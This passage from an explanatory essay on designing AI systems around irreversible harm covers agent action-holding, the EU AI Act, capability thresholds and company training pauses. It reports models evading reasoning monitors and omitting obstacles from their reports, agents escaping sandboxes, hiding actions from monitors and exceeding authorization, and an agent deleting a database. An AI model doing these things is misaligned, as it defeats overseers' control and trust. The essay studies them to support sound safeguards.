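| 3 | Safety systems shut down and cool the reactor | A conventional program blocks doses above the maximum |
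| 4 | Operators limit a severe accident and contain the radioactive material | Nurses watch the patient and keep antidotes ready |
| 5 | Emergency services protect people outside the plant | The hospital traces and treats everyone who received a wrong dose |

The upper rows are mostly fail-safe design and the lower rows mostly safe-to-fail design. How much effort each level deserves depends on whether the damage can be undone. Levels 4 and 5 provide much of the protection for a drug with a reliable antidote, but they come too late for a drug that kills within minutes, where nearly all the protection has to come from the first three levels. The levels also have to fail independently. Level 2 adds little if the monitor is a copy of the model that proposes the doses.

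OpenAI uses the same term for its own safeguards, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It relies on different layers at each stage. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it depends more on monitoring and isolation. It keeps the model off the internet, restricts what the model may do, and runs it on virtual machines. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product.

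Monitoring, one of these layers, may be getting weaker. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model the company released in November 2026. In some tests, that model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Even so, isolation has to make up for any loss in monitoring.

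### Holding an agent's irreversible actions

With an AI agent, designers can apply the four questions to individual actions. They sort the agent's possible actions into those it may take freely, those that have to wait, and those it may never take. A separate program receives each request and holds the ones that have to wait. The agent's login must not have permission to carry out the held actions, or the agent could bypass the program.

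Designers can hold an action in at least three ways. With confirmation, a person approves the action first. This suits payments and messages to customers, which nobody can fully take back. With a delay, the program notifies a person and carries out the action later unless somebody cancels it. Nobody has to reply, but somebody has to read the notice in time. With recoverable deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, the program hides the data at first and erases it later. This interrupts work the least, but it works only for stored data, not for physical actions such as giving a patient a drug.

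Holding only the irreversible actions for a person to check keeps the work manageable. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 67 hours a day. If 1 percent of the actions are irreversible and the program holds only those, checking takes 40 minutes a day.

The person also needs an accurate description of what she is approving. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The separate program should therefore write the description itself, based on the request, and include facts such as how many records the action would delete. The approval should cover only that exact action, so that an agent with permission to delete one folder can't delete another.

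This sorting can miss harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. An agent allowed to edit records freely can destroy a database by overwriting every record, without ever asking to delete anything. A limit on edits per hour would catch this, and keeping old versions of each record would make the damage reversible.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what people use the AI for. The duty closest to this procedure is in *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

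In this article, "fail-safe plans" probably means something like a fallback or a safe state. The wording allows either design approach, sets no maximum failure rate, and doesn't address whether people can undo the damage. A provider could meet the requirement for both the scheduling software and the dosing software by giving each a spare server, although a spare server would not prevent or correct a wrong dose. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for scaling robustness, human oversight and the Act's other controls to the risk. Reversibility would be a sensible addition.

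These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's dosing software. Until then, the hospital has to write such requirements into its contracts.

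### Thresholds, pauses and a shelved release

AI companies have applied prevention at a different point, before a model reaches users. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and test each new model against them. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, for example, covers models that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

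Designers need to know both what a model can do, which a threshold measures, and what its failure would do in a particular place, which the four questions cover. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not need exceptional ability to do so, because its login gave it too much access.

Test results can also disagree. According to thezvi, OpenAI's broader tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI rated the model "High", one level below Critical, and began preparing safeguards for the higher level. Preparing early makes sense because a company that underestimates a model's help with biological weapons may not be able to correct the mistake.

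OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company halted some of its reinforcement learning, and Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model got limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

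During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. If training had continued, a model might have found them first. But outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs are complete. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

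In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, which said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

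By the four questions, prevention made sense here. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI could have withdrawn the model later, but it couldn't have undone what the model had done in customers' systems. If a model goes beyond its instructions and then describes its work badly, customers may not notice in time.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months later. OpenAI's safety report rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but more likely to omit obstacles. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 in the extra time.

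Anthropic applied prevention even earlier. On 30 November it said it had postponed pre-training, the first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security as the reason, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait could reveal faults that appear quickly, but Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so two weeks without a visible problem would be weak evidence that a new model is safe.

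### Irreversibility that people recognise too late

The procedure depends on people answering its first question correctly, and they often learn that a loss is irreversible only after it has happened. Suppose the hospital reviews 100 functions, five of which could do irreversible harm. Its staff recognise three of the five and are unsure about 15 other functions, which include the fourth. If they restrict these 15 as well as the three, they protect against four of the five but slow down 14 functions unnecessarily. They leave the fifth unrestricted because it looked harmless to everyone.

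Because of cases like the fifth, even functions that pass all four questions should start with limited exposure. This reduces the number of people harmed, unless a single use can do the full damage, but it doesn't make the harm reversible.

The hospital can do more about irreversibility that develops slowly. Once a year, it can withdraw the AI from one ward for a day and record how many extra hours the staff need. If they need 5 extra hours in the first year, 12 in the second and 30 in the third, working without the AI is becoming harder, and the hospital can hire or retrain people while somebody still knows how to do the work.

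### Competition

Prevention costs money and takes time, and a competitor who skips it may win the customers. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, reviewed 333 sources for a British safety charity and found that pressure to deploy quickly can displace governance and assurance, though the review doesn't measure how often this happens. OpenAI describes the same pressure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company often doesn't know what standards its rivals follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing. If that applied to all its work, a rival without such monitoring could do a fifth more with the same chips.

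Restrictions can also weaken from one release to the next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that, with GPT-6.2, OpenAI openly sold hacking abilities it had limited to approved security teams two weeks earlier. This probably overstates the change, because according to the safety report, only a smaller, separately approved group will get the version that refuses fewer hacking requests. For everyone else, the protection is the model's refusals, which OpenAI reports it had to adjust after finding the models easier to trick.

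The companies have paused despite competition, but only briefly or partially. Anthropic, for example, is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run and a regulator to have the power to ban a model's release.

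OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Rules like these would remove much of the advantage of skipping prevention, at least in the countries that adopt them. They would also suit companies that have already paid for the safeguards, so lawmakers should look for independent support before accepting the details.

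The hospital is in a better position than the AI companies. Coldicutt and colleagues note that AI in engineered systems gets much more scrutiny than consumer products. The hospital can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't announce its updates or keep the previous version available.

### Careless release

A company that can undo its mistakes quickly may try less hard to avoid them. Suppose a firm has ten faulty updates a year, each costing $1 million, for a total of $10 million. It builds a fast rollback system that cuts the cost of each to $100,000. It then tests less, and the number of faulty updates rises to 40 a year. The yearly total is now $4 million, so the firm is still better off.

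But suppose also that one faulty update in 20 causes an injury that no rollback can repair. Such injuries have then quadrupled, from one every two years to two a year. The firm's accounts show a 60 percent saving, but the people who are injured get little of it.

There is little direct evidence that easy rollback makes developers more willing to release risky updates. OpenAI attributed its decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update to good test results and users' approval, not to how easily it could undo the release. The incentive is still plausible, because protection from a risk can encourage people to take more of it, as when they build houses behind a levee.

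A company can limit failures by deciding how many it will accept in a quarter and stopping new releases once it reaches that number. Software engineers call this an "error budget". Irreversible harms need a separate budget, because otherwise a large drop in recoverable failures will hide them. The company should also count a function as recoverable only after it has timed a real rollback and found the people the failure affected.
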